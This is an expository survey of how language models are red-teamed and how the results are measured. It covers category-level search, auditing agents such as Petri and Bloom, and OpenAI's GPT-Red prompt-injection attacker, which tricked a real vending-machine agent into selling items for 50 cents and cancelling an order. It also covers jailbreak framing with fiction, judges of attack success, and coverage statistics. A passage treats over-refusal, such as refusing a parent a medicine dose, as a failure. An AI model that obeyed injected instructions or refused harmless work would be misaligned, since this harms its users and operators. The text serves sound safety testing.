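A tester who has found one bad reply doesn't know how many users will meet the same problem. Automated search often finds a prompt so odd that nobody else would type it, while a fixed list of ordinary questions is too short to catch rare failures. Abstractive red teaming instead searches for categories of request, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Rahn, Qi and colleagues developed the method in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and describe it in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language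 Model Character* (2026).

Testing a category takes six steps.

1. A model trained on real users' queries proposes a category.
2. A second model writes several realistic queries that fit it.
3. The target answers them.
4. A scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist".
5. A filter model identifies queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the search can favour surprising failures.
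6. The average score of the queries becomes the score of the category.

Rahn and colleagues searched for high-scoring categories in two ways. The first, category-level reinforcement learning, trains the model that proposes categories but not the model that writes the queries, so the queries stay natural and varied.

The second method, query-category iteration, keeps a pool of the queries that have produced the worst answers. A strong language model looks for what these queries have in common and describes it as a new category. The program then tries queries from that category with some of its features removed, along with queries from random categories, and adds those that produce the worst answers to the pool. If the worst queries are all in Chinese, ask about future technology and request a list, trying smaller combinations of those features helps show which of them matter.

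Rahn and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Opus 4.1, against 12 principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. With the same number of queries, both methods consistently found worse categories than random sampling. Query-category iteration tended to find them faster, especially when few queries were allowed.

The failures came from harmless requests. One model, asked to predict the future of technology, replied that AI would rule humanity. Another, asked about the disadvantages of Paris, warned about "aggressive migrants". A request for funny names of academic courses for women produced sexist ones. Predictions of AI supremacy were far more likely when the question was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list, a combination that a human tester would be unlikely to think of.

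Categories reveal failures that ordinary users would meet, because many different users can send requests that fit the same category. Suppose a service gets 10 million queries a day, one in 100,000 falls in a given category, and the model fails on 30% of those. Users will see about 30 failures a day. Even if the example campaign's 10,000 prompts resembled ordinary traffic, they would have only about a 3% chance of triggering one. Once testers know the category, they can produce the failure whenever they like, and the developer can write training examples for it.

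This argument depends on how realistic the generated queries are. Rahn and colleagues trained their models on public collections such as WildChat, and a company's own users may ask different things. The same scoring model guides the search and measures the result, so a category can score well because the model misjudges it.

### Agents that hold whole conversations

Some failures appear only after several turns. For example, a model may criticise a weak business plan at first, then call it brilliant after the user has sounded disappointed three times. Auditing agents search for these failures by conversing with the model themselves.

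Anthropic released an auditing agent called Petri as a free tool in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to check whether the target model flatters people about bad business plans. A model called the auditor then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. Another model reads the transcript and scores it.

Petri's auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different message. Any API caller who can resend an edited conversation can do the same. The auditor can write the opening words of the target's answer too, but only on services that allow it.

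Petri is meant for exploration. Its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), works in four stages to measure a behaviour that the researcher has already chosen.

1. An agent reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
2. It invents detailed scenarios in which the behaviour might occur.
3. It runs the scenarios, playing the user and any tools.
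4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including going along with a user's delusions.

Bloom was tested on ten models, each with hidden instructions to behave in a different odd way. It distinguished nine of them from the same model without the instructions. The exception was the model told to promote itself, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The best judge's scores agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

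The choice of agent can change the result considerably. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, one planted quirk raised the score by only 1 point, compared with about 6 for the other agents. A low score may therefore mean that the agent was bad at bringing out the behaviour. The number of conversations can also mislead, because with Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, 50 conversations come from ten scenarios and four variations of each.

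In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 new scenarios and changes intended to make the tests harder for models to recognise. The next version, Petri 3.0, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately and includes Bloom for closer study of chosen behaviours. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can run tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. This makes the tests more realistic, but a caller with only query access usually has neither the prompt nor the software. In May 2026, Anthropic gave the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

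### GPT-Red and search at a larger scale

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacking model trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, the training done after a model's initial training on text. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. This requires control over those documents as well as the ability to query the target model. GPT-Red otherwise uses the usual loop of sending an attack, observing the response and revising the attack.

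OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a varied group of defending models. The defenders trained at the same time and were rewarded for resisting attacks while still completing their original tasks. Each scenario had its own threat model.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios that it hadn't trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and the humans in 13%. A program can make many more attempts than a person, so the gap doesn't show that its individual attempts were better. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It got the machine to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

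After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on that model. This is good evidence that the model resists GPT-Red, but an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often, so it matters how varied GPT-Red's attacks were. OpenAI argues that improving defenders force GPT-Red to find "stronger and more diverse attacks", but gives no measurement of diversity.

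### Do more successful attackers become repetitive?

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) reports a small experiment in which attackers and defenders also trained together. Tava trained three attackers, each starting from Qwen2.5-14B, against a much smaller defender. The attackers got a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no bonus for novelty.

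To measure diversity, Tava had each attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. A second model turned every attack into an embedding. For each request, Tava calculated the average distance between pairs of attacks and then compared the totals:

diversity retained = sum of average distances after training / sum of average distances before training

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
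|---|---|---|---|
| First-try success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Diversity retained | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Diversity retained, comparing attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Share of final successes framed as fiction or hypotheticals | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attackers became much more successful but lost over a third of their original diversity. Some of this loss occurred because their attacks got longer, and the embeddings of long texts tended to be closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity had still fallen by about 30%.

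The attacks became less varied only in later rounds. After four rounds, the first attacker succeeded on its first try for 42% of requests, and its attacks were 8% more diverse than at the start. A tester who wants many kinds of failure might therefore do better with an early version of an attacker than with the final one.

Tava's experiment covers only one training method. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the reported margins of error may be too narrow. Without a comparison to a defender that stayed fixed during training, the result doesn't show that self-play causes narrowing, but it does show that a defender that keeps training doesn't always prevent it. GPT-Red faced a varied group of defenders and a much wider range of scenarios, which may have helped.

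Padmakumar and colleagues found that, among their trained models, the more successful ones also wrote more varied attacks. This mostly doesn't conflict with Tava's result, since it compares trained models only with one another. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained models, which agrees in direction with Tava. Adding a diversity reward helped in one setting, where the attacker wrote more varied attacks than the untrained model and did better on new goals. In another, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

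Wang and colleagues compared attack methods rather than stages of training. The table shows some of their results for GPT-5.2. Diversity is the average distance between successful prompts, so higher numbers mean more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 0.820 |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 0.795 |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| GPTFuzzer | 11.0% | 0.528 |
| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0.174 |
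| CipherChat | 14.5% | 0.055 |

EvoSynth and Mousetrap had similar success rates, but EvoSynth's prompts were far more varied. More queries didn't guarantee success. GPTFuzzer made 9,705 calls, nearly as many as the example campaign, but succeeded on only 11% of requests.

Some of the diversity scores should be read with caution. Rainbow Teaming is designed to produce variety but scored almost zero. Its success rate on GPT-5.2 was 0.5%, probably one success among 200 requests, and diversity can't be measured from a single prompt. HADES has a diversity score of 0.604 for its successful prompts, although its listed success rate is 0%. Two methods that vary images also scored almost zero, perhaps because the measure compared only their text.

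### How the choice of measure changes the answer

All three studies measure diversity with embeddings, but they compare different sets of prompts.

| Study | Prompts included | Which prompts are compared | What the result is set against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tava | All valid attacks | Those written for the same request | The same attacker before training |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Successful attacks | Those with the same general goal | The untrained model and other trained models |
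| Wang and colleagues | Successful attacks | Those for all requests together | Other attack methods |

Suppose an attacker is looking for flattery about a poem and about a business plan. It writes eight nearly identical prompts about the poem, 0.02 apart, and eight nearly identical prompts about the plan, also 0.02 apart. The distance between a poem prompt and a plan prompt is 0.6. Comparing only prompts for the same request, as Tava does, gives a diversity of 0.02. Pooling all 16 gives 56 pairs at 0.02 and 64 pairs at 0.6:

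(56 × 0.02 + 64 × 0.6) / 120 ≈ 0.33

The pooled score is more than 16 times as high, even though the attacker has written only one prompt per request and reworded it slightly. Most of the score comes from the requests, which the tester chose. Padmakumar and colleagues' measure is partly open to the same problem, because their attacker's instructions already contained varied examples and disguises.

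Counting only successful prompts also changes the comparison, because an attacker that tries ten tricks and succeeds with one may look repetitive. The count is a reasonable measure of the failures found, but a poor measure of how widely the attacker searched.

Embedding distance can also fail to distinguish a reworded trick from a new one. By Tava's measure, the first and third attackers retained the same share of their diversity. Yet 79% of the first attacker's final successes used fiction or hypotheticals, while the third attacker's were spread over four main strategies. This could happen if the third attacker used different strategies for different requests but repeated itself within each request. Tava assigned the strategy labels automatically with the same embedding model, so they aren't an independent check. It would be better to have people read a sample of the prompts and name the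 trick in each.

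## When does a reply count as a failure, and when are two failures the same?

All of these searches rely on a judge to decide which replies are failures. If the judge is inaccurate, it steers the search towards replies that aren't failures and away from ones that are. Even with an accurate judge, the tester still doesn't know how many different failures the bad replies represent.

### Writing the rule before choosing the judge

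Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the rule that defines a failure from the judge that approximates that rule. The rule might be what an expert would decide under a company's policy, while the judge is whatever is practical to run on thousands of replies. A precise rule can still be a bad one. Their example is a rule that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure, which anyone could apply perfectly but has nothing to do with safety.

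Many researchers never state a rule for when a reply counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left it to the judging model.

The rule must specify whether a reply fails whenever it does what the request asked or only if it could cause harm. If someone asks for fake news and the model writes an obviously joking headline about a car that runs on pizza, it has complied, but nobody would be misled. Wan and colleagues required plausible harm for fake news, but they counted any weapons instructions as a failure, even if the steps wouldn't work.

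Refusals can be failures too. If a model refuses to tell a parent the right dose of a children's medicine, the parent may guess. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its filters can block harmless security work when it is unclear whether a request is safe. If testers counted only harmful replies, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To catch wrongful refusals, testers need to include harmless requests, mark in advance which prompts should be answered, and exclude service errors recorded as refusals.

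### Four kinds of judge

String matching checks a reply for fixed phrases. One common version counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a stock refusal. This takes little compute and is consistent, but it misses refusals in unusual words. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents to keep detergent away from their children, but the string matcher recorded a success. Other versions look for harmful phrases and can wrongly flag a refusal that quotes the request.

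A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it tends to miss harms outside its categories. A language model used as a judge follows written instructions, so the tester can change what counts as a failure without training anything.

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies, which came from two Llama models under one attack. One of the researchers labelled every reply and found 48 real successes. The table shows the errors of four of the judges against those labels.

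| Judge | Real successes missed, out of 48 | Other replies flagged, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation. It is also given only the reply, not the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs. These errors affected the two models unequally. Llama-3 was the more vulnerable model when judged by OpenAI Moderation, and Llama-2 was when judged by the HarmBench classifier, although the human labels showed little difference between them.

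GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer matched the human labels most closely. When GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5 instead, the success rate was 4.6% if a 3 counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

Language models that judge replies sometimes flag harmless ones and sometimes miss harmful ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 of a model's verdicts and found 43 false alarms and only 3 misses. All 43 false alarms were replies that began with a clear refusal and then added something harmless, such as advice on prevention. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) missed harmful replies more often than it flagged harmless ones. Of 270 replies that experts checked, it missed 26 harmful ones, mostly subtle, and wrongly flagged about 10.

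Human experts also disagree. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was safe 82% of the time, while a language model agreed with the majority of three experts 90% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one other person. With three experts and a yes-or-no question, 82% agreement between pairs means that the average expert sided with the majority 91% of the time, about as often as the model did.

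Experts can also judge only replies on subjects they know. The researcher who labelled the replies in Wan and colleagues' study could tell whether code would work, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Someone judging doses of medicine would need to check them against a reliable reference.

### Why most flagged replies can be false alarms

Real failures are usually rare, so even a modest rate of false alarms can swamp them. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, make this argument with three quantities. Sensitivity, η, is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The false-positive rate, φ, is the share of good replies that it flags. Prevalence, π, is the share of all replies that are real failures. Precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, is then

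precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 replies in the example campaign are real failures, so π is 5%. A judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 30% of the good replies will flag 450 real failures and 2,850 good replies. Only 14% of those 3,300 flagged replies are real failures. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of good replies, it would flag 545 replies and its precision would be 83%. A person who spends two minutes on each flagged reply would need 110 hours to check the 3,300 replies and about 18 hours to check the 545.

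A tester can also pass the flagged replies to a second judge. The middle row below uses Noumi and colleagues' example of a judge that catches 85% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of good replies.

| Judge | Real failures flagged | Good replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, φ = 30% | 450 | 2,850 | 14% |
| The same judge, then an independent second one | 383 | 285 | 57% |
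| One judge, φ = 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |

The second judge removes most of the false alarms but also loses 67 real failures. It helps only if its mistakes differ from the first judge's, so asking the same model again with a different prompt adds little.

The 30% is a rough figure for the string matchers in red-teaming tools. It depends heavily on the replies being judged, though Noumi and colleagues treat it as a property of the judge. String matching wrongly flagged under 3% of the good replies in Wan and colleagues' experiment, but 67% in one of the sets Davis and colleagues used. Testers therefore need to measure their judge's errors on a sample of replies from their own campaign, including some that the judge didn't flag.

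*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports very low precision for one judge. People read 6,642 replies that the judge had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts only 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round.) Four other judges did little better than chance at telling which of these replies were harmful. The test was hard because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly marked harmless. But a search keeps only the replies its judge flags, so these are the cases that matter for its results.

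False alarms can also change which attack appears best. One attack in that study sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply, so the judge has many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison this attack ranked first, but multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision moved it to last.

Adding judges doesn't always help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had five models re-judge every apparent success and required at least four to agree. This rule removes erratic verdicts, but not mistakes that most of the models share.

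Noumi and colleagues recommend a third verdict, "unscoreable", for replies that the judge can't evaluate, such as those that a filter cut short. Many tools record such replies as failed attacks. Noumi and colleagues expect that this hides real model failures, because a filter is most likely to cut off a reply when an attack is working.

### Reconstructing the request from the reply

In October 2026, Davis and colleagues published a method that replaces the question "Is this reply harmful?" with a narrower one, "What request would this reply answer?"

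1. A language model sees only the reply and writes the request that its content would answer. It ignores anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. If nothing is left, the attack has failed.
2. The model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. For each decoy, the model sees the original request, the reconstruction and the decoy, with the last two in random order. It picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
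4. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons.

In the detergent case, the reconstruction might be "warn parents about the dangers of laundry detergent". That isn't a request for an advertisement telling children to eat detergent, so the model should choose neither and the attack should count as failed.

Davis and colleagues ran the method with three small language models on three sets of replies that people had labelled. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, for StrongREJECT, a set in which 291 of 1,361 replies were real successes. The plain judge is the same language model answering yes or no when asked whether the reply complied.

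| Method | Model | Real successes caught | Other replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Qwen 3.5 9B | 191 | 114 | 63% |
| Reconstruction | Ministral 3 8B | 167 | 93 | 64% |
| Reconstruction | Gemma 4 12B | 205 | 95 | 68% |
| Plain judge | Qwen 3.5 9B | 10 | 7 | 60% |
| Plain judge | Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 8 | 71% |
| Plain judge | Gemma 4 12B | 163 | 105 | 61% |
| String matching | None | 278 | 716 | 28% |

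Reconstruction had the lowest average error on this set, 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.165 to 0.191 for the plain judges. On the HarmBench set, its average error was 0.224, compared with 0.389 for the plain judges. Davis and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision with the share of real successes caught and is 1 for a perfect judge. Reconstruction scored 0.61 to 0.69 on StrongREJECT and 0.54 to 0.79 on HarmBench. String matching scored 0.74 on HarmBench, better than reconstruction with two of the three models.

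Davis and colleagues present the method as missing some successes in order to avoid false alarms. This fits its results on plain refusals, which it almost never flagged. On StrongREJECT, however, its main advantage with Qwen and Ministral was catching far more successes than the plain judges, which flagged hardly anything. It still missed 30% to 43% of the real successes there, and 29% to 61% on HarmBench.

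The method also made results depend less on the choice of judging model. For one attack, the success rates with the three plain judges were 6%, 10% and 88%. With reconstruction, they ranged from 36% to 48%. Each figure comes from a separate run of only 50 attempts, so not all of the variation is due to judging.

Reconstruction would not detect the dosing error. A reply that gives the wrong dose still answers the parent's question, so the reconstructed request would match the original. A broad campaign needs other judges for such failures.

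### Turning failures into failure modes

To check whether a bad reply belongs to a failure mode, a tester repeats the prompt and then changes one thing at a time. For example, the tester who got a reply with a wrong dose might send five versions of the question 20 times each.

| Version of the question | Wrong doses in 20 replies |
|---|---|
| Original, with the child's weight in pounds | 9 |
| Different wording, weight in pounds | 10 |
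| Another medicine, weight in pounds | 8 |
| Original, with the weight in kilograms | 0 |
| Weight in pounds, with a reminder to convert it | 1 |

The error depends on the unit, not on the wording or the medicine. The reminder nearly removes it, so the model is probably skipping the conversion. The tester can't look inside the model to confirm this, but can give the developer a condition that triggers the failure.

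The tester should then group failures by cause. Wrong doses of two different medicines belong together if both come from a skipped conversion. A wrong dose that comes from confusing two brand names is a separate failure mode, even if the question is almost the same. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups failures by both the question and a description of the error. It also compares failures at the edge of a group with similar questions that the model answered correctly, to find where the failure mode stops.

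Results from other models can also help show which failures belong together. *FailureScope* (2026) looked at how 18 models did on 1,253 hard tasks and found that the set of models that failed a task was a better guide to grouping than the task's text. The groups were still only loosely separated, and the method requires running every task on many models.

A plausible explanation for a failure can prove wrong when tested. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. For each failure, a language model proposed a cause, and the researchers built "sibling" tasks that kept the supposed trigger but changed the setting. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling task might be to query a database and save the result.

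They tested 119 explanations in this way. In 48 cases the error did not recur in any sibling, in 26 it recurred in some but fewer than two-thirds, and in 20 it recurred in at least two-thirds. The other 25 had fewer than three siblings, too few to judge. So about half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings had no support outside the original task. Some of them may still be right, since a cause that produces the error in one task out of four would produce no errors in three siblings 42% of the time.

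### How the grouping rule changes the count

ProbeAgent also shows how much the number of failure modes depends on the grouping rule. It sorted the same 961 failures in three ways. Eight fixed categories put 264 failures under "incomplete work", which covers both agents that planned but never acted and agents that did the work but never delivered it. Linking any two failures that seemed to share a cause gave 23 groups. One of these contained 650 failures, because a failure could be linked to a second, and the second to a third, even when the first and third were unrelated. Also requiring each group's members to be more like one another than like anything outside the group gave 505 groups.

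The finest grouping, with 505 groups, isn't necessarily the best, because each group contains fewer than two failures on average and most therefore provide little evidence of what recurs. In a separate check, two people read 30 failures, each shown with a description of its own group and a description of a similar group. They accepted the correct description 90% of the time, but also accepted the similar group's description about one time in six. Some similar groups may therefore represent the same failure mode.

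A practical rule is to merge two groups of failures if the same change to the prompt removes both. Whatever rule testers use, they should apply it to every model they compare, because a model with 505 failure modes under one rule may have 23 under another.

### Sorting the example campaign

Suppose people read the 3,300 flagged replies in the example campaign, confirm the 450 real failures and sort them by cause into 40 types.

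| Times seen | Types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| 3 to 10 times | 12 | 70 |
| 11 to 40 times | 7 | 150 |
| More than 40 times | 3 | 206 |
| Total | 40 | 450 |

Three types account for 46% of the confirmed failures, so fixing them would nearly halve the total but leave 37 types in place. The 12 types seen once might be rare slips, because the campaign sent each prompt only once. Sending each of those 12 prompts another 20 times would take 240 queries. Testers can also use the number of types seen once to estimate how much they have missed.

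The judge's errors affect this table too. If nobody had read the flagged replies, the 2,850 false alarms would have formed their own groups, and the largest "failure mode" might have been refusals that quote the request. The 50 real failures that the judge missed could include every failure of some type. For example, a judge with no category for misinformation could miss all of it, however often it occurred.

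### Grading severity

Testers disagree about how severe a failure is, as well as about what counts as one. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that in June 2026 researchers at Amazon and other companies found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic temporarily cut off public access to the model. Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its severity is still disputed.

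Anthropic later proposed a scale, noting that no agreed one existed. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and is based on factors including how much capability a jailbreak adds and across how many tasks. People who share a scale can still apply it differently. Software security has long had a standard severity score from 0 to 10, but *Narratives Mislead* (2026) shows that interpreting one of its components differently can change a bug's score by up to 1.4 points, sometimes enough to change its severity level.

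As with the five scores in OpenAI's contest, a combined total can hide how dangerous a flaw is. Wei and colleagues had experts score each finding from 1 to 10 on four scales and combined the scores:

total = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × breadth + 0.2 × novelty + 0.2 × reproducibility

They called a finding "high-severity" if the total was at least 7, and 21 of their 47 findings met that threshold. A flaw with a severity of 6 can therefore get the label while one with a severity of 9 does not, so it is safer to report severity separately.

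### Measures that reward findings over volume

A tester can raise the failure count just by sending more prompts like those that already caused failures. The measures below make this harder, but each has a weakness.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unique validated findings | Types left after people check the replies and merge duplicates | Very fine grouping raises it |
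| Reproducibility | Share of repeats that fail, with the number of repeats | A rare but dangerous failure scores low |
| Novelty | Findings absent from a named list of known flaws | A short list makes old flaws look new |
| Severity | Number of findings at each grade | An average hides the worst finding |
| False positives | Share of flagged replies that people reject | A judge that flags very little can score well |

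Wei and colleagues' experiments show why a raw count of failures isn't enough. Their full method found 47 vulnerabilities, 12 of them new. When they dropped the requirement to cover every category, the total fell only to 44, but those vulnerabilities came from just two of the six categories. When they removed the limit on the number of prompts, the total rose to 52, but they found only about 1.1 vulnerabilities per 100 prompts, down from 4.7.

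A high attack success rate can hide a similar problem. In the ProbeLLM experiments, PAIR eventually got a wrong answer from the tested model on 90% to 99% of its starting questions, depending on the benchmark. But 77% of the failures it found on one Llama model didn't fit into any group, compared with 37% for ProbeLLM's own method. A developer who received PAIR's results would find few patterns to fix among the many wrong answers.

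## How much has been covered, and what does finding nothing show?

The example campaign found 40 types of failure, but that count doesn't show how many types it missed. Suppose the company is worried about replies that give out a private person's home address, and none of the 10,000 replies did this.

### The upper bound after no findings

If each prompt from the generator has a chance q of triggering the failure, the chance that 10,000 independent prompts all miss it is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The tester can work out how large q could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

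(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, testers would have seen at least one failure in a campaign of this size more than 95% of the time. At a million similar requests a day, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 failures daily.

| Prompts without a failure | 95% upper bound | Cases a day at a million similar requests |
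|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The calculation assumes that the judge detects every case. If it misses 10% of them, the tester has only bounded 0.9q, so the bound on q rises to 0.03% / 0.9, or about 0.033%. That correction is small, but the 10% has to be the miss rate for leaked addresses, not for failures overall.

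The prompts also have to be independent, which the MLCommons prompts are not. If a failure depended only on the seed, 10,000 prompts built from that benchmark's 264 seeds would amount to 264 trials, and the upper bound would be about 1.1%.

The bound applies to one failure named in advance. A tester who wants 95% confidence about 20 failures that didn't appear in testing can allow each only a 0.25% chance of being missed, which doubles the bound for each to about 0.06%. The bound also applies only to requests similar to the generator's. If requests about private people are ten times as common among real users as in the generator's output, users could see ten times as many leaks.

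### The chance of a new type

A tester can't name the failures that nobody has thought of, but can estimate how often they would turn up. The method is Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next prompt shows a new type ≈ types seen once / prompts = 12/10,000 = 0.12%

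To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 10,000 prompts at random. There is a 12 in 10,000 chance that it triggered a failure type that no other prompt did. That type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 results. Because the prompts are independent, the one set aside is no different from a fresh one.

The same result follows from algebra. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n prompts is Σᵢ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the expected total probability of the types still unseen after n − 1 prompts.

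At 0.12%, the tester should meet a new type after about 830 more prompts, and a million similar requests a day would produce about 1,200 failures of unseen types. The estimate doesn't say whether these would belong to a dozen types or to hundreds. Ecologists use a related formula, Chao1, to estimate the minimum number of unseen species from the number seen once and twice. In the example campaign, 12 types appeared once and 6 appeared twice:

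unseen types ≥ about 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

That would make at least 52 types in all, so the campaign has found at most about 77% of them. But the types it found account for about 97% of failures, since new types make up only 0.12 of the 4.5 percentage points. Anyone reporting coverage should therefore state whether the figure is a share of types or a share of failures.

The Good–Turing estimate is itself uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies it to facts in training data, quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

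1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For N = 10,000 and γ = 0.05, this is about 5 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 0.12%. The guarantee is wide because it holds for any distribution of types. A common approximation, √(12 + 2 × 6) / 10,000, puts the typical error in this campaign at about 0.05 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on how findings are grouped. If a reviewer decides that four of the 12 single findings belong to larger groups, the estimate falls to 0.08%.

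### From fuzzing to users' reports

Software testers faced the same problem before language models were common. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to try to crash it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared fuzzing to an ecological survey of a rain forest, in which each input is an individual animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species.

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, without crashing it. Böhme instead counted paths, the routes that inputs take through the program's code. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Böhme treats an undiscovered crash as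 one kind of undiscovered behaviour, so the chance of finding anything new is an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash.

Someone who tests a language model by queries has no code paths to count. If the example campaign had found no failures, no failure type would have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, which is too optimistic. The tester would have to use the 0.03% upper bound or Laplace's rule of succession, which Böhme also discusses. Under this rule, the chance of a failure on the next try is 1/(n + 2), here about 0.01%, if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test. The tester could also sort all replies into kinds, including good ones, but most new kinds would be harmless, so the resulting limit on the chance of a failure would be very loose.

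*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the same fraction to software about to be released. It counts encounters by people who try the software early, so the result describes what users will encounter, whereas a fuzzer's estimate describes only what the fuzzer will encounter. The method needs records of how many users ran into each defect, because in a list with one entry per defect, every defect would seem to have appeared once.

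They call the fraction an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. A developer with a single sample could easily underestimate the risk, so this bound is much less reliable than the 95% bound on a named failure.

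Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also argue that the estimate covers defects hidden behind other defects, since a user has to get past the outer one first. This is true only until the software changes. Once a developer repairs a common defect, users can reach whatever was behind it, and the count has to start again. The same applies after a company retrains a model, because retraining can change the replies to any prompt.

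A type that has appeared once is hardly better understood than one that has never appeared. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the idea to situations that have appeared too few times to judge reliably. In the example campaign, the Good–Turing estimate for the total probability of types seen exactly once is 2 × 6/10,000, or 0.12%. Types seen never or once would then account for about 0.24% of prompts.

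### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

These estimates assume that every prompt comes from the same distribution, though that distribution can be lopsided. Böhme's example is a compiler fuzzer that generates programs with loops more often because loops have exposed more bugs in the past. The estimates are valid for that fuzzer as long as its distribution doesn't change partway through.

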